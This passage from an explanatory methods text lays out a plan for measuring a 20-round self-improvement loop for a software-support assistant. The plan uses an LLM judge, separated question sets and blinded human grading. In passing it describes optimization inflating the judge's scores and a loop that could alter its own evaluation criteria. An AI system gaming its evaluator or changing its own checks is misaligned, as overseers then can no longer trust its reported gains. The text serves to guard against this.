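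The correction must use outputs from the final system, because optimization changes the judge's errors. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge overstated accuracy by 51 points before training. Subtracting 51 points from the 94% pass rate after training would give 43%, more than twice the true accuracy of 20%. A developer who has already paid for labels on early drafts must therefore pay for new labels on the final outputs.

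### A plan for a 20-round project

Suppose a team has 20 rounds to improve an assistant that answers questions about a company's software, and each answer either passes or fails. Before starting, the team chooses the judge, the rubric and the rule for keeping a revision, and it keeps them unchanged throughout. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that if an improvement loop can also change its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what is being measured. The team then divides its questions as follows.

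| Questions | Who grades the answers | What the generator learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 for development | LLM judge | Scores and critiques | Every round |
| 5,000 for selection | LLM judge | Keep or discard | Once per round |
| 200 before round 1 and 200 after round 10 | LLM judge and people | Nothing, unless the team stops the run | Twice |
| 740 for the final check | LLM judge and people | Nothing | Once, after round 20 |

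Feedback on the development questions can be as detailed as is useful for improving the generator, because the team will not base any claims on those scores. If the answers are short and exact, and a trial shows that the judge can produce them, the judge should answer each question before seeing the generator's answer. It should also grade each version without seeing the comments it made on earlier ones.

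The selection questions release at most 20 bits. By the counting bound, the final version's score on these questions is within 4.2 points of the judge's average on fresh questions, with 95% confidence. This holds only if nothing else the generator receives depends on the selection questions. A team that needs every kept revision to be a real improvement can replace its rule with REUSE.

The two batches of 200 help the team catch a growing proxy gap in time to act. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of answers, chance alone could make the judge's overstatement appear to change by about 9 points between batches. The team therefore stops and repairs the judge if the overstatement has grown by more than 10 points. It never uses these questions as a check again.

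Someone outside the team holds the final 740 questions, which should come from the customers and products that the assistant will serve. After round 20, the team freezes its system. People then grade the original and final assistants' answers without knowing which is which. This takes 1,480 human verdicts, in addition to the 400 from the earlier batches. The LLM judge also grades the final assistant's answers.

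Suppose an LLM judge passes 91% of the final assistant's answers on the development questions, 86% on the selection questions and 85% on the final questions. People pass 76% of the same final answers. The drop from 91% to 85% suggests that the system overfitted the development questions, while the selection score was within a point of the final one. The judge also overstates the final pass rate by 9 points, the difference between its 85% and people's 76%.

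The team can then claim, with 95% confidence, that people would pass between 71% and 81% of the assistant's answers to questions of this kind. If the final assistant passed 95 questions that the original failed, and failed 55 that the original passed, the team can also report a gain of 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9. It can be at least about 90% confident that both intervals are correct. It can't claim that each revision it kept was an improvement, or that the result applies to a different product. If it now uses the human grades to improve the assistant, the 740 questions become development data, and the team will need new questions for its next claim.
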